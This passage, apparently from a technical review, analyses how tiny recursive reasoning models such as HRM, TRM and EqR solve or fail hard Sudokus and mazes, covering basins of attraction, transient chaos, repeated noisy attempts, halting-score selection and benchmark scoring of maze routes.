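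The small gains from the second and third digits may be more revealing than the jump at the fourth. Allowing two digits per blank recovered only two of the 469 failed drafts. It would have recovered most of them if the correct digit had been in second place wherever the first was wrong. In nearly every failed puzzle, at least one blank has its correct digit in fourth place or lower. This is a larger error than a close call between two digits, but it may affect only one of a puzzle's 55 to 60 blanks, since one such blank is enough to make the decoder fail.

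The jump at four digits has no obvious explanation. Clues rule out many digits in every cell, so a model that only ranked permitted digits above forbidden ones would often have the correct digit in its top four. Comparison with a decoder that ranked digits by the clues alone would show how much of the gain comes from TRM's further computation, but Krishna and colleagues don't include one. They also chose to highlight four digits after seeing the results on the same puzzles.

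All 469 failed grids break the rules of Sudoku, so a simple checker could have identified every failure without knowing the solution and let only those runs continue. In the longer runs, Attention-B solves 206 of its failures by step 512. This is close to the 223 that the decoder recovers, but it isn't known whether the two sets are mostly the same puzzles. If they were, the scores at step 16 would indicate which runs are on their way to a solution.

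### Are the unsolved puzzles harder?

The obvious explanation for the three groups is that some puzzles are more difficult. Sudoku-Extreme's difficulty ratings, which count tdoku's guesses, don't support it.

| Group, attention version | Median rating | Middle half of the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 27 | 14 to 42 |
| Late | 24 | 11.5 to 39 |
| Persistent | 20 | 13 to 28 |

The puzzles that TRM never solves are rated slightly easier than those it solves early. Among the puzzles it does solve, it tends to solve the ones rated harder slightly earlier (the correlation is about −0.10 in both versions). In the MLP version, the rating is almost unrelated to whether the model ever solves a puzzle.

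Difficulty clearly matters over a wider range of puzzles. On 100 easier Sudokus with 46 to 58 blanks, both versions solve every puzzle within 16 steps. The attention version solves 21 at the first step, and the MLP version solves 66. Among the hard puzzles, though, tdoku's guess count may measure the wrong kind of difficulty. Some puzzles on the forum's list of the hardest have a rating of only 2, so a puzzle that people find exceptionally hard can be easy for tdoku.

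Other measures might better explain the difference between early and late puzzles. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of another kind of Sudoku network, selects hard puzzles by the share of blank cells that a solver can't fill with its logical techniques and has to search for. Another possible measure is the length of the chain of deductions. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, chain length is strongly related to solving time in the standard version of the network, but the correlation is only 0.32 in a recursive version, which solves 80% of its puzzles at the first stage. If TRM resembles the recursive version, even chain length would explain only a small part of the difference.

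### What the longer runs mean for "failure" and "guessing"

A wrong answer at step 16 is poor evidence that TRM can't solve a puzzle. Studies that compare solved and failed runs at that step group runs that would solve the puzzle later with runs that would still fail at step 512. In the attention version of TRM, more than two thirds of the failed runs would solve the puzzle later. The same may be true of HRM, whose state also tends to keep changing in failed runs, but nobody has shown this by running HRM to step 512 on these puzzles.

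The results fit only part of Ren and Liu's account of guessing. TRM's solutions arrive suddenly, as HRM's do, and because tiny disturbances grow, the exact step at which a late solution arrives is partly accidental. But TRM's late runs pass through dozens or hundreds of wrong drafts without settling, then settle on the correct answer. If the model stopped at the first fixed point it reached, right or wrong, as Ren and Liu propose, many runs would settle on a wrong answer. Most persistent runs are still moving, although 30% of the persistent states examined at step 512 have a gain below 1 along their direction of travel, so a minority may have settled on a wrong answer.

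TRM keeps changing its draft until it reaches one that its update leaves unchanged, which is usually the solution. The changes could be unsystematic and still succeed, because the update tends to change incorrect drafts and leave correct ones alone. TRM could also be refining its draft gradually, if each draft brings it closer to the solution in a way that the size of its steps doesn't show.

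## Why some runs get stuck: basins of attraction

An unsolved run may be permanently stuck in the basin of a wrong answer, or it may be taking a long detour to the solution. Extra steps help only in the second case. Two studies have tried to map where runs go from different starting states, and two others changed the training so that solutions would attract more runs.

### Failed runs on a plateau

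In *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search*, Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) describe TRM on Sudoku-Extreme as searching a landscape of attractors rather than refining an answer. Using sparse autoencoders, they found that the model forms a hypothesis early and its features then settle into a nearly periodic pattern. They think these later updates mostly stabilize the answer. In a projection onto principal components, runs diverged within the first few steps and then descended into local minima that depended on the starting state. Failed runs levelled off at a high loss instead of exploring further.

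This resembles Ren and Liu's account of HRM, but a run can go through many wrong drafts with about the same loss. TRM later solves most of the puzzles it has missed at step 16, so a plateau within the usual 16 steps is weak evidence of a stable attractor.

The periodic pattern may come from TRM's update schedule. Each outer step runs three rounds, each with six updates to z_L and then one to z_H. Even if every outer step ended in the same state, z_L could pass through several values within a step and repeat them in the next. Features recorded after every inner update would then look periodic even though the run had reached a fixed point. In a genuine cycle, the states at the ends of successive outer steps would differ.

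### Transient chaos and tangled basins

A system is chaotic if small differences between its states keep growing, so that two runs that start in nearly the same state soon differ widely. In transient chaos, the differences grow only until the runs reach an attractor, and then they shrink. TRM shows signs of transient chaos, since small disturbances grow while a puzzle is unsolved and mostly fade once it is solved.

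A rule for decimals between 0 and 1 shows what this does to prediction:

```
first decimal is 1:   stop at the correct answer
first decimal is 9:   stop at the wrong answer
any other digit:      delete it and move the rest one place left
```

A run from 0.4271 goes to 0.271, 0.71 and 0.1, and then stops at the correct answer. Moving the digits one place left makes the difference between two nearby states ten times larger. The following three starts agree to five decimals:

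| Start | Step at which the run stops | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.274381 | 6 | correct |
| 0.274389 | 6 | wrong |
| 0.2743855062431 | 13 | correct |

The start fully determines the answer, but predicting the answer can require knowing the start very precisely. The first few decimals are enough only if they include a 1 or a 9. Each further decimal settles 20% of the remaining cases. The table compares this rule with a simpler one that gives the correct answer for every start below 1/3 and the wrong answer for every start above it.

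| Decimals known | Answer still open, digit rule | Answer still open, single border at 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 64% | 1% |
| 3 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

Under the digit rule, the two basins are finely interleaved. Starting points between 0.2 and 0.3 have the same arrangement of correct and wrong answers as the whole range from 0 to 1, and so do those between 0.27 and 0.28. The boundary between the basins is a fractal, meaning that it shows new structure at every magnification.

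The uncertainty exponent, α, measures how much knowing the starting state more precisely improves prediction. If ε is the error in the starting state, the share of starting states with an uncertain outcome is proportional to ε^α. For the single border, α is 1, so making ε ten times smaller cuts that share by 90%. For the digit rule, α is about 0.097, so the same gain in precision cuts it by only about 20%.

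Now suppose that a 9 also led to the correct answer. Every run that stopped would be correct, but the number of steps it took would still depend on digits far past the decimal point.

### Mapping slow and fast starts

In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) mainly study this last situation, in which runs reach the same answer after different numbers of steps. They tested Equilibrium Reasoners (EqR), a version of TRM with different training, on Sudoku-Extreme. They also tested FPRM on mazes, a small language model called Parcae on arithmetic puzzles, and TRM on ARC-AGI-1. Their results therefore don't cover HRM, or Sudoku runs of TRM with its usual training.

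For each puzzle, they kept the weights fixed and varied the starting state along two random directions, u and v:

```
start = z₀ + a·u + b·v
```

They measured how common fractal patterns are using a 200 × 200 grid of values of a and b, or 40,000 runs per picture. They turned off the noise that EqR normally adds, so that each start had one definite outcome, and recorded the settling time, which is the number of steps until the decoded answer stopped changing. On harder puzzles, neighboring starts often had very different settling times, and the pictures showed intricate patterns that continued when the researchers zoomed in.

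To measure this, they divided each picture into small boxes and calculated how mixed the settling times in each box were:

```
entropy of a box = −sum of p · ln p
```

Here p is the share of starts in the box with a given settling time. If all starts take 5 steps, the entropy is 0, and if half take 5 and half take 9, it is 0.69. Basin entropy is the average over all boxes. Using at least 300 pictures for each pair of model and task, Lai and colleagues found that basin entropy rose strongly with the average settling time. They found a similar relationship with other models on mazes and arithmetic.

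They conclude that slowdowns are "an inevitable consequence of problem hardness," but the correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Settling times are whole numbers, so they have less room to vary on a puzzle that takes two steps on average than on one that takes fifteen, and some of the correlation could arise without any fractal. The average settling time also measures how hard a puzzle is for that particular model. For TRM on the hardest Sudokus, Krishna and colleagues found almost no relation between solving time and the difficulty rating from a conventional solver.

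The uncertainty exponent is a better test because it measures how the boundary changes with scale. Lai and colleagues found that some models produce true fractals, while others produce "slim fractals," whose boundaries become simpler at higher magnification. For a slim fractal, knowing the starting point more precisely eventually improves prediction about as much as it does for an ordinary boundary.

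The choice of puzzles also limits what the study can show about failures. Lai and colleagues left out pictures in which fewer than 90% of the starts reached the model's final solution, or in which more than 1% were still changing at the step limit (24 outer steps for EqR on Sudoku). This excludes puzzles that have a strong rival answer or regularly need dozens of steps. The statistics mostly describe how long successful runs take, and only indirectly help explain why other runs get stuck.

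### When a wrong answer becomes a saddle

Lai and colleagues attribute the delays to saddles near almost-correct answers. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts nearby states along some directions and repels them along others, so a run can linger near it before leaving. In one comparison, two runs started close together, but one went fairly directly to the solution while the other took a detour. During the detour, the decoded Sudoku was nearly complete but had repeated digits. On mazes, the slow regions corresponded to dead ends.

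An almost-correct draft is not by itself evidence of a nearby saddle, because many runs produce such a draft shortly before they finish. The researchers therefore also measured the largest difference that arose between the decoded answers from neighboring starts. This difference was larger on puzzles where the model changed its draft more often. That fits their explanation, but runs that change their drafts often also have more chances to differ from their neighbors.

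The clearest evidence comes from a much smaller model that Lai and colleagues trained. It solves systems of eight equations in eight unknowns modulo 3, so each unknown is 0, 1 or 2 and there are 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model had several attracting fixed points, most of them wrong, and runs moved smoothly to a nearby one.

After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points became unstable and runs began to reach the correct answer. Basin entropy rose abruptly at the same time. The Jacobian's eigenvalues, which measure whether disturbances grow or shrink along particular directions, confirmed that unstable directions had appeared. Disturbances grew only in the unknowns that required several steps of elimination, not in those the model could find by direct substitution.

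In this small model, chaos is a side effect of being able to leave wrong answers. HRM's delayed successes could be explained if its wrong answers also change from attractors to saddles during training, but this hasn't been tested in HRM or TRM.

Transient chaos alone also doesn't explain why TRM's chance of solving a still-unsolved puzzle falls so sharply over a long run. Under the digit rule, a run from a random start has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, however long it has already lasted.

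### Widening the solution's basin

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, propose that these models generalize by learning attractors that correspond to correct solutions. TRM starts every training run from the same state, so it practices only on the paths that lead from there. For EqR, Huang and colleagues draw a new random start for each run. They also shorten every inner update by 5% and add a little noise:

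```
z ← z + 0.95 · (f(z) − z) + 0.01 · noise
```

Training now rewards the model for reaching the same solution from many starting states and after many small disturbances. This should widen the solution's basin, although the loss doesn't explicitly require the state to settle.

| Training and number of outer steps | Sudokus solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Usual TRM training, 16 steps | 84.8% | 44.9% |
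| Random starts, 16 steps | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Random starts and noise (EqR), 16 steps | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| EqR, 64 steps | 93.0% | 88.9% |

The mazes come from a new set in which each maze has only one shortest path, not from Maze-Hard, and the maze models are much smaller than the original TRM. At 16 steps, the new training removes about two thirds of the failures on these mazes but only a tenth of those on Sudoku. The Sudoku gain is probably real, since five training runs averaged 86.2% with the changes and 84.3% without them, but it is small for a method designed to remove the main cause of failure.

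Extra steps help more. On a random sample of 2,048 test Sudokus, EqR solves 84.3% with 16 steps, 90.9% with 64, 94.6% with 256 and 96.1% with 1,024. The attractor account predicts such an improvement, but TRM with its usual training also improves, although it needs 3.76 times as many steps as EqR to reach 93% on this sample. So extra steps help even without the new training, which makes them more effective. It may do so by widening the solution's basin, shortening the detours within it, or both.

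Huang and colleagues also found that accuracy rises as the average update gets smaller, and they take this as evidence that reaching an attractor and solving the puzzle are linked. But because solved TRM runs settle while most unsolved ones keep moving, solving more puzzles would reduce the average update no matter what allowed the model to solve them.

They measured dependence on the starting state by comparing the accuracy from one random start with the average over 128. The difference on Sudoku was 3.58 percentage points for TRM, which hadn't been trained with random starts, and 0.13 for EqR. Even so, the start, or the noise along the way, must decide EqR's outcome on at least 7% of the puzzles in the sample, because with 64 steps, choosing among 128 runs raises its accuracy from 90.9% to 97.9%. The 0.13 is probably a difference between overall accuracies, in which gains on some puzzles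 cancel losses on others.

How the starting state affects a run depends on the puzzle. Huang and colleagues ran 512 random starts on 256 Sudokus and described four patterns. Some puzzles had no correct attractor that the runs could reach. Others had both correct and wrong attractors, a correct attractor with a narrow basin, or a correct attractor with a broad one. More steps should help most when the correct basin is broad, while new starts should help when a wrong attractor competes with the correct one. The researchers illustrate each pattern but don't report how common it is, so we can't tell which causes most failures.

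Depth alone did not replace repetition. A network with 42 separate blocks solved 2.6% of the test Sudokus, while an equally deep network that applied two blocks 21 times solved 32.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attractors, though. The network with separate blocks had about 20 times as many parameters and fitted 93.8% of the training data, so it may have failed because it memorized that data.

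### Penalizing a state that keeps moving

Viakhirev and colleagues, in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, train for a fixed point directly. They add the size of the last update to the loss:

```
loss = error in the answer + 0.05 · |last state − previous state|
```

The actual penalty also includes a learned factor that controls how far each update moves the state. Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models on Sudokus with 20%, 35% or 50% of the cells blank, using 800 examples at each level, and tested them on puzzles with more blanks. These tests are quite different from Sudoku-Extreme. Only about 6% of the puzzles in the first harder group have a single solution, and any valid completion counts as correct.

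| Training | Solved with 16 steps | Best result with up to 128 steps | Effect of one step on a small disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | 19% | 34% | shrinks by 6% |
| Without the penalty | 1% | 3% | grows by 11% |

The last column gives the estimated average growth rate of disturbances over many steps, in the direction where they grow fastest. Removing the penalty changes both how the state moves and how much the model gains from extra steps, which is better evidence of a link between the two than a correlation across different models. Another version penalized changes in the output but left the hidden state free to move. It solved none of the harder puzzles, so making the answer stop changing wasn't enough.

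Settling isn't enough to solve a puzzle either. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.2 reduced accuracy on the harder puzzles to between 5% and 16%. With a weight of 1, the state settled very strongly and the model solved its training puzzles perfectly, but it solved none of the harder ones. This fits Lai and colleagues' equation solver, which settled smoothly on wrong answers before it learned to leave them.

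Settling did make extra steps safer. Viakhirev and colleagues compared 164 models, across several tasks, that had learned their task reasonably well. None of the 17 models that settled lost more than 0.4 percentage points when given more steps. But 30% of the models in which disturbances neither clearly grew nor shrank lost more than 10 points, as did 22% of those in which disturbances grew.

The model they call EqR solved only 1% of the harder Sudokus, even with extra steps, which seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' results. But their version includes a penalty on movement that isn't in the published training procedure. Without the penalty, extra steps raised accuracy from 14% to 34%. The 1% result therefore isn't evidence against random starts and noise, and the improvement shows that a model can benefit from extra steps without an explicit penalty.

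### Fixed points, cycles and wandering

The studies disagree about what happens in a stuck run, partly because they use different evidence and define "attractor" differently. Efstathiou and Balwani infer stable attractors in TRM from a flat loss. Krishna and colleagues measure the state directly and find that it is still moving at step 512 in most unsolved runs.

Huang and colleagues use "attractor" for fixed points, stable regions and small sets of states that a run keeps revisiting, so a run can be stuck in an attractor while its state keeps changing. This definition fits more of the evidence than one limited to fixed points, but it makes the claim that failed runs are in wrong attractors harder to disprove.

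| What holds the run | Does the state keep moving? | Does it repeat? | Will extra steps help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fixed point | no | yes, at every step | no |
| Cycle of wrong drafts | yes | yes, after a fixed number of steps | no |
| Chaotic attractor with only wrong drafts | yes | no | no |
| Transient chaos on the way to the solution | yes | no | yes, but the delay is hard to predict |

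Evidence for cycles is mixed. Viakhirev and colleagues looked for closed loops in the paths of their models' states and found none. But their models were small and trained on different puzzles with a different procedure from TRM's, so this result doesn't rule out cycles in TRM. Huang and colleagues decoded a TRM Sudoku run in which one cell mostly switched between 2 and 6 before the model found the solution. This may not have been a cycle, because the rest of the grid may have been different each time.

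TRM's runs on the hard Sudokus it hasn't solved by step 512 could include all four kinds in the table. Comparing each state with all earlier states in the same run would identify fixed points and cycles. It couldn't distinguish a chaotic attractor from a very long detour, because a run that solves the puzzle at step 2,000 looks much like one that never will until it reaches the solution.

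## Repeated attempts at the same puzzle

HRM and TRM can often solve a Sudoku they have failed if the second attempt differs slightly from the first. Researchers have renamed the digits, used weights from another point in training, and added random noise to the states, and each change leads to correct solutions for many of the failed puzzles. Ren and Liu take this as evidence that HRM guesses.

### Renamed digits and other checkpoints

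Ren and Liu made nine copies of each test puzzle by renaming its digits and ran HRM on all of them. They expected the copies to make little difference, because HRM's training already includes puzzles with renamed digits.

Ren and Liu also varied the weights by trying the puzzle with ten checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved regularly during training. The checkpoints came from the second half of a single training run and were about 1,000 training steps apart.

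Both methods use only the runs that HRM's halting head stops within the step limit, and the final answer is the most common one among those runs. The table gives the share of test Sudokus solved with the usual training and with Ren and Liu's repaired training, which mixes in easier puzzles.

| Attempts | Usual training | Easier puzzles mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten checkpoints | 64.2% | 79.3% |
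| Renamed copies | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

Most of the rise from 55.0% to 96.9% comes from the repeated attempts. The easier training puzzles raise single-run accuracy by only 4.9 points, and the repeated attempts add the other 37.0. If every checkpoint tries every copy, the result in the last row takes at least 90 runs per puzzle, so 96.9% isn't comparable with single-run scores. Glass and colleagues make the same point about the highest accuracies reported for TRM's successors.

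Mixing easier puzzles into the training data raises the gain from the checkpoints from 9.2 to 19.4 points, but hardly changes the gain from renaming. Perhaps the new training makes the checkpoints differ more in which puzzles they fail, or makes the halting head more reliable. Ren and Liu don't report how each checkpoint does alone or how many runs stop, so we can't test either explanation from the table.

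### What independent attempts would achieve

If each of the nine copies had an independent 55% chance of success, HRM would solve nearly every puzzle at least once:

```
1 − 0.45⁹ = 0.9992
```

Renaming actually brings HRM to 73.2%, but the two numbers measure different things, because one correct run isn't always enough to win a vote. How much the vote matters depends on what the wrong runs do. The next table again assumes nine independent attempts, and also that every correct run stops.

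| Behavior of the wrong runs | Puzzles solved by vote |
|---|---|
| They never stop, so they don't vote | 99.9% |
| They stop, each with a different wrong grid | 99.1% |
| They all stop with the same wrong grid | 62.1% |

The observed 73.2% lies within this range, so it doesn't prove that the attempts are related. But independent attempts could produce a score this low only if wrong runs often stopped and agreed on all 81 cells. More likely, the copies tend to fail on the same puzzles.

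For example, suppose HRM always solves 37% of the puzzles, never solves 27%, and has an even chance on each attempt at the other 36%. A single run would then solve 55% on average, and nine runs would solve about 73% at least once. These shares are invented to fit the two scores, but they show that the chance of success can vary widely between puzzles when the average is 55%.

Better evidence on shared failures comes from TRM. In *Speed is Confidence*, Dillon (2026) compared separately trained TRMs. Each solved 85.9% of the Sudokus, and 92.9% were solved by at least one model. His measure of overlap implies that there were two models, in which case both failed on about 7% of the puzzles, rather than the 2% expected if failures were independent. When one model fails on a puzzle, the other therefore has about an even chance of failing too.

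In *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*, Corbett, Sood and colleagues (2026) took Sudokus that TRM fails to solve in its ordinary, deterministic run and made 16 new attempts at each, with random noise in the states. Their results separate shared failures from the effect of voting.

| Attempts at previously failed Sudokus | Solved |
|---|---|
| One noisy run | 35.7% |
| Most common answer of 16 | 79.5% |
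| At least one of 16 correct | 88.4% |
| At least one of 16, if all were independent with a 35.7% chance | 99.9% |

Failures shared between attempts account for the gap of about 11 points between the last two rows, and voting loses another 9 points. Both effects probably lower Ren and Liu's result for renaming too, although their vote should lose less because it excludes runs that never stop.

Dillon also renamed the digits in 2,037 puzzles that TRM had failed. TRM solved 1,820 of them (89%) under at least one of eight renamings. The 2,037 failures don't fit the reported accuracy of 85.5%, which implies about 5,600 failures on the 38,400 test puzzles. The 89% is close to Corbett and colleagues' 88.4%, but the discrepancy in failure counts is a reason to treat it with caution.

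The 217 puzzles that TRM didn't solve under any renaming of the digits began with an average of 3.1 cells where only one digit was possible, compared with 12.3 in the solved puzzles. So the outcome doesn't depend only on chance, because some puzzles offer few easy deductions and TRM fails them however the digits are renamed.

### Noise in the states

Unlike renaming the digits, which changes the input, adding noise changes only the model's states. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) add random numbers to TRM's latent state at every outer step. They run the model 100 times on each puzzle, for 64 outer steps per run, and keep the answer that the halting head scores highest. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rises from 87.3% to 98.75% without retraining.

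Corbett and colleagues make 16 runs of the usual length, adding noise after every inner update, and copy promising runs and drop weak ones along the way. This raises accuracy from 85.9% to 98.0%, but keeping all 16 runs and choosing the best at the end gives 98.1%.

By contrast, Ren and Liu mostly made HRM unstable when they disturbed its state directly. TRM may tolerate noise better, or the amount of noise may have differed.

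A single noisy run solves 84.3% of the test puzzles, slightly fewer than the 85.9% that TRM solves without noise. The noisy run solves about 5% of the test puzzles that the ordinary run fails, so it must fail between 6% and 7% that the ordinary run solves. Noise mostly changes which puzzles TRM solves, and the benefit comes from having several different runs to choose from.

Sghaier and colleagues describe noise as a way to escape "bad basins", regions where a run stays for many steps without becoming more accurate. In 100 noisy runs on one failed puzzle, 8 reached the solution and 92 stayed in the same region as the original run. At that rate, a handful of attempts could easily all fail, as the first five did.

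However, a test of when the noise matters suggests that most rescued runs may avoid such regions rather than escape from them. The test uses 25 noisy runs of 16 steps each on Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of logic puzzles that includes ordinary Sudokus.

| When noise is added | Puzzles with at least one correct run |
|---|---|
| Never (one run) | 81.2% |
| Start only | 93.6% |
| Every step | 94.4% |
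| Second half only | 85.9% |

Starting from a different state gives nearly all of the gain. Adding noise in the second half, when runs may already be stuck, rescues far fewer of them. This could be partly because those runs have less time to finish, but the result is consistent with a model whose outcome depends strongly on its starting state.

Adding randomness to the output barely helps. Sghaier and colleagues also ran TRM normally and then drew each cell's digit at random according to the model's probabilities. With 25 draws for each of 1,000 Sudokus, the share of puzzles with at least one correct grid rose only from 88.9% to 89.0%, compared with 98.4% for 25 noisy runs. Drawing each cell separately can't coordinate the changes needed to fix a wrong grid. A changed state goes through all the later updates, which can produce a consistent grid. If TRM is guessing, it guesses a path for the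 whole state and still relies mostly on the updates to turn that guess into a solution.

### Choosing the right run

Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify the correct one, and Dillon proposes choosing the one that finishes first. He ran three separately trained TRMs on four rotations of each puzzle, 12 runs in all, and accepted the answer from the first run that the halting head stopped. This solved 97.2% of the Sudokus, compared with 91.5% when he averaged the runs' probabilities. It also took about a tenth of the computation, because the remaining runs could end as soon as one had stopped.

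The chosen answer was right 99.2% of the time when at least one run stopped after the first outer step, and 78% of the time when the first stop came after eight or more steps. This is good evidence that halting time predicts correctness, but Dillon's explanation, that speed itself is a sign of confidence, is less well supported. A run stops only when the halting head predicts that its answer is correct, so choosing the first run to stop also chooses a run with a high score. Averaging is also a weak comparison, because it blends correct grids with unrelated wrong ones.

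Corbett and colleagues ignored speed and picked whichever of 16 noisy runs had the highest halting score at the end. This solved 98.1% of the Sudokus, the same share for which at least one run was correct. Sghaier and colleagues found that racing runs can lower accuracy. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, trying runs one after another until one had a high halting score solved 94.9% of the puzzles. Racing 50 runs at a time solved 92.3%, because a larger group is more likely to include a wrong run that gets a high score early. The halting score therefore seems to matter more than speed for choosing a correct run, though speed is a useful shortcut.

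Halting time also partly reflects puzzle difficulty. Dillon reports a correlation of 0.61 between TRM's halting step and the number of steps a backtracking solver needs. Krishna and colleagues found almost no such relation, but they looked only at very hard puzzles, whereas Dillon sampled the whole benchmark.

Rodrigues and Kang's probes could barely identify which cells of HRM's draft were wrong, but TRM's halting head, a linear layer that reads z_H, classifies whole Sudoku drafts as correct or incorrect almost perfectly. Classifying a whole draft may require much less information than locating its errors. The failed TRM grids that Krishna and colleagues checked all broke the rules, so a general sign of conflict in the state would be enough to identify them as wrong.

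With much stronger noise, though, the head's choices on Sudoku-Extreme fall from 98.5% to 80.0% correct, while voting loses less than 4 points. The head is also poor at choosing among runs on the same maze. Of 100 noisy runs per maze, at least one matches the reference path on 95.7% of mazes, but the head's choice matches on only 84.5%, barely above the 83.8% of a single run without noise. Accepting any shortest path raises the three figures to 98.0%, 91.3% and 90.8%, so requiring the reference path explains only part of the problem.

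### Why a sound solver can also need restarts

Conventional search programs are a counterexample to Ren and Liu's idea that deliberate reasoning should gain less from repeated attempts than guessing does. Dillon points to algorithm portfolios, which run several solvers in parallel and stop when one succeeds. They suit randomized algorithms that always give correct answers but take an unpredictable amount of time.

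Suppose a solver finishes a puzzle in either 10 steps or 10,000, with equal probability, depending on its first choice. With a limit of 16 steps per attempt, a single attempt succeeds half the time, while at least one of nine independent attempts succeeds 99.8% of the time. Restarts help this much even if every deduction the solver makes is valid.

Renaming digits can have the same effect on a solver with no randomness. The conventional solver in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* took a long detour because it tried a 6 before an 8. If the puzzle's 6s and 8s had been swapped, it would have tried the correct digit first and skipped the detour. With a tight enough time limit, it would have failed the original and solved the renamed copy. So when HRM fails a puzzle but solves a renamed copy, this shows that the digits' names affect its path, but not that its steps are guesses.

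Longer runs can test both accounts. If each step were a fresh guess with the same chance of success, one run of 1,600 steps should do about as well as 100 runs of 16. A systematic search should also do well with 1,600 steps if it is efficient enough, because it doesn't return to possibilities it has ruled out. Sghaier and colleagues compared these two ways of using 1,600 steps on the Sudokus in Pencil Puzzle Bench.

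| Use of computation | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| One run of 16 steps | 62.9% |
| One run of 1,600 steps | 74.2% |
| 100 noisy runs of 16 steps, chosen by the halting head | 96.9% |

A short run from a different state can solve most of the puzzles that the long run fails to solve. The chance of success per step evidently falls over time, as it does in Krishna and colleagues' longer runs. This is evidence against fresh guessing and against an efficient search that keeps track of what it has tried. A state that stays in an unproductive region or repeats a cycle would explain the result better.

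TRM doesn't always get stuck like this. In a control experiment on Sudoku-Extreme in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, running ordinary TRM from 20 random starts and taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 83.6% to 91.2%. A single run of 320 steps, which used about the same total computation, solved 92.1%. Continuing from the old state was about as useful here as starting again, although restarts could have done somewhat better if the vote discarded some correct answers.

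Training can also make a single run much more reliable, as Dillon's method shows. During training, the model starts from four different values of z_L, and only the attempt with the lowest loss contributes to the weight update. At test time, a single run solves 96.9% of the Sudokus. Huang and colleagues got a much smaller gain from training with random starts alone, so selecting the best attempt may matter, although the two studies also used different training setups. A single run at test time can evidently provide much of the benefit of repeated attempts, which would be hard to explain if each run succeeded only by luck.

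## Mazes: routes that form in the first steps

On hard Sudokus, TRM may produce dozens of wrong answers before it reaches the solution. On mazes, both models find most of their routes within two or three outer steps, and their answers change little afterwards. HRM's two states seem to have different roles on mazes than on Sudokus. Many of the maze answers that the benchmark counts as failures are usable routes.

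### How early the routes appear

Rodrigues and Kang decoded HRM's answers on 300 test mazes and counted a route as valid if it connected start and goal without crossing a wall or branching. Krishna and colleagues ran an attention version of TRM on 1,000 mazes and counted only routes identical to the reference route, so the two columns below aren't directly comparable.

| After outer step | HRM, valid routes | TRM, exact matches |
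|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7% | – |
| 2 | 88.7% | 79.0% |
| 3 | – | 80.0% |
| 16 | about 93% | 78.8% |

Rodrigues and Kang number their steps from 0, and their step 0 must be the answer after the first outer step. Before any update, z_H is the same for every maze, so it couldn't decode to a valid route.

Most of the route seems to be in z_H after one outer step, with the second step mainly closing gaps. A linear probe on z_H predicts whether a cell lies on the reference route with 98.2% accuracy after the first step and 98.8% after the last. Always answering "no" would be right about 88% of the time if the probe's test cells were typical of the grid. The jump from 24.7% to 88.7% probably makes the second step look more important than it is, because a route missing even one cell is invalid.

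The later steps add almost nothing. Freezing z_H from step 4, which amounts to stopping the run there, raises HRM's share of valid routes by 0.7 points. Copying z_H from step 10 into step 15 of the same run raises it by 0.6 points, whereas the same swap lowered accuracy on Sudoku. These gains are only six or seven mazes in 1,000 and could be chance, but neither result suggests that the states keep improving.

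Rodrigues and Kang suggest that HRM finishes early because the whole maze is visible from the start. Ren and Liu suggest that mazes may be easier for neural networks than Sudokus, which have a more combinatorial structure. But a network without recurrence that Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained did worse on mazes than on Sudokus. Mazes seem to need a lot of repeated computation, most of which HRM does in its first 12 inner updates.

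### Valid routes that count as failures

Many mazes have more than one good route, but the benchmark accepts only one. In this small maze, S is the start, G is the goal, # is a wall and * marks the route:

```
maze       reference   answer A    answer B
S . .      S * *       S . .       S * .
. # .      . # *       * # .       . # *
. . G      . . G       * * G       . . G
```

Answer A is as short as the reference and just as good. Answer B follows the reference but leaves out the corner, so it connects nothing. Exact matching rejects both. More lenient measures rank them the wrong way round:

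| | Cells that match | Path F1 | Valid shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 of 9 | 0 | yes |
| Answer B | 8 of 9 | 0.80 | no |

Path F1 measures the overlap between two routes. It is twice the number of shared route cells divided by the total number of route cells in both grids.

The same reversal occurs in TRM's results. Of its 1,000 final answers, 212 differ from the reference, but 191 of these are valid routes and 21 are broken. The broken routes have a higher average path F1 (0.901) than the valid ones (0.871), because a broken route can follow the reference almost all the way.

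Of the 191 valid routes, 75 are as short as the reference. Accepting them raises TRM's score from 78.8% to 86.3%. The other 116 are longer, by 2.1 cells on average. On a grid without diagonal moves, two routes between the same cells can differ in length only by an even number of cells, so nearly all of the 116 must be two cells longer. The reference routes are over 110 cells long, so these answers are less than 2% longer than the shortest route.

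HRM's results are similar. About 92% of its final routes are valid, but its published exact-solve rate is 74.5%, so roughly 18% of its answers are valid routes that the benchmark rejects. The scores don't show how many of these are shortest routes.

Part of the mismatch comes from inconsistently marked routes in TRM's training data, which Glass and colleagues corrected. A failed maze is therefore weaker evidence about how the model solves problems than a failed Sudoku, since each Sudoku has only one solution.

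### Zeroing a state and replacing it

Rodrigues and Kang repeated their Sudoku interventions on HRM's mazes. The table gives the percentage-point change in the share of valid routes. Without intervention, the share is 93.5% on the 200 mazes used for zeroing and 92.0% on the 250 pairs used for copying.

| Change during the run | To z_H | To z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
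| Zeroed at step 12 only | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Zeroed at step 15 only | −38.5 | loss of at most 4.5 |
| Copied from another maze at step 4 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Copied from another maze at step 15 | −26 | loss of 43 to 56 |

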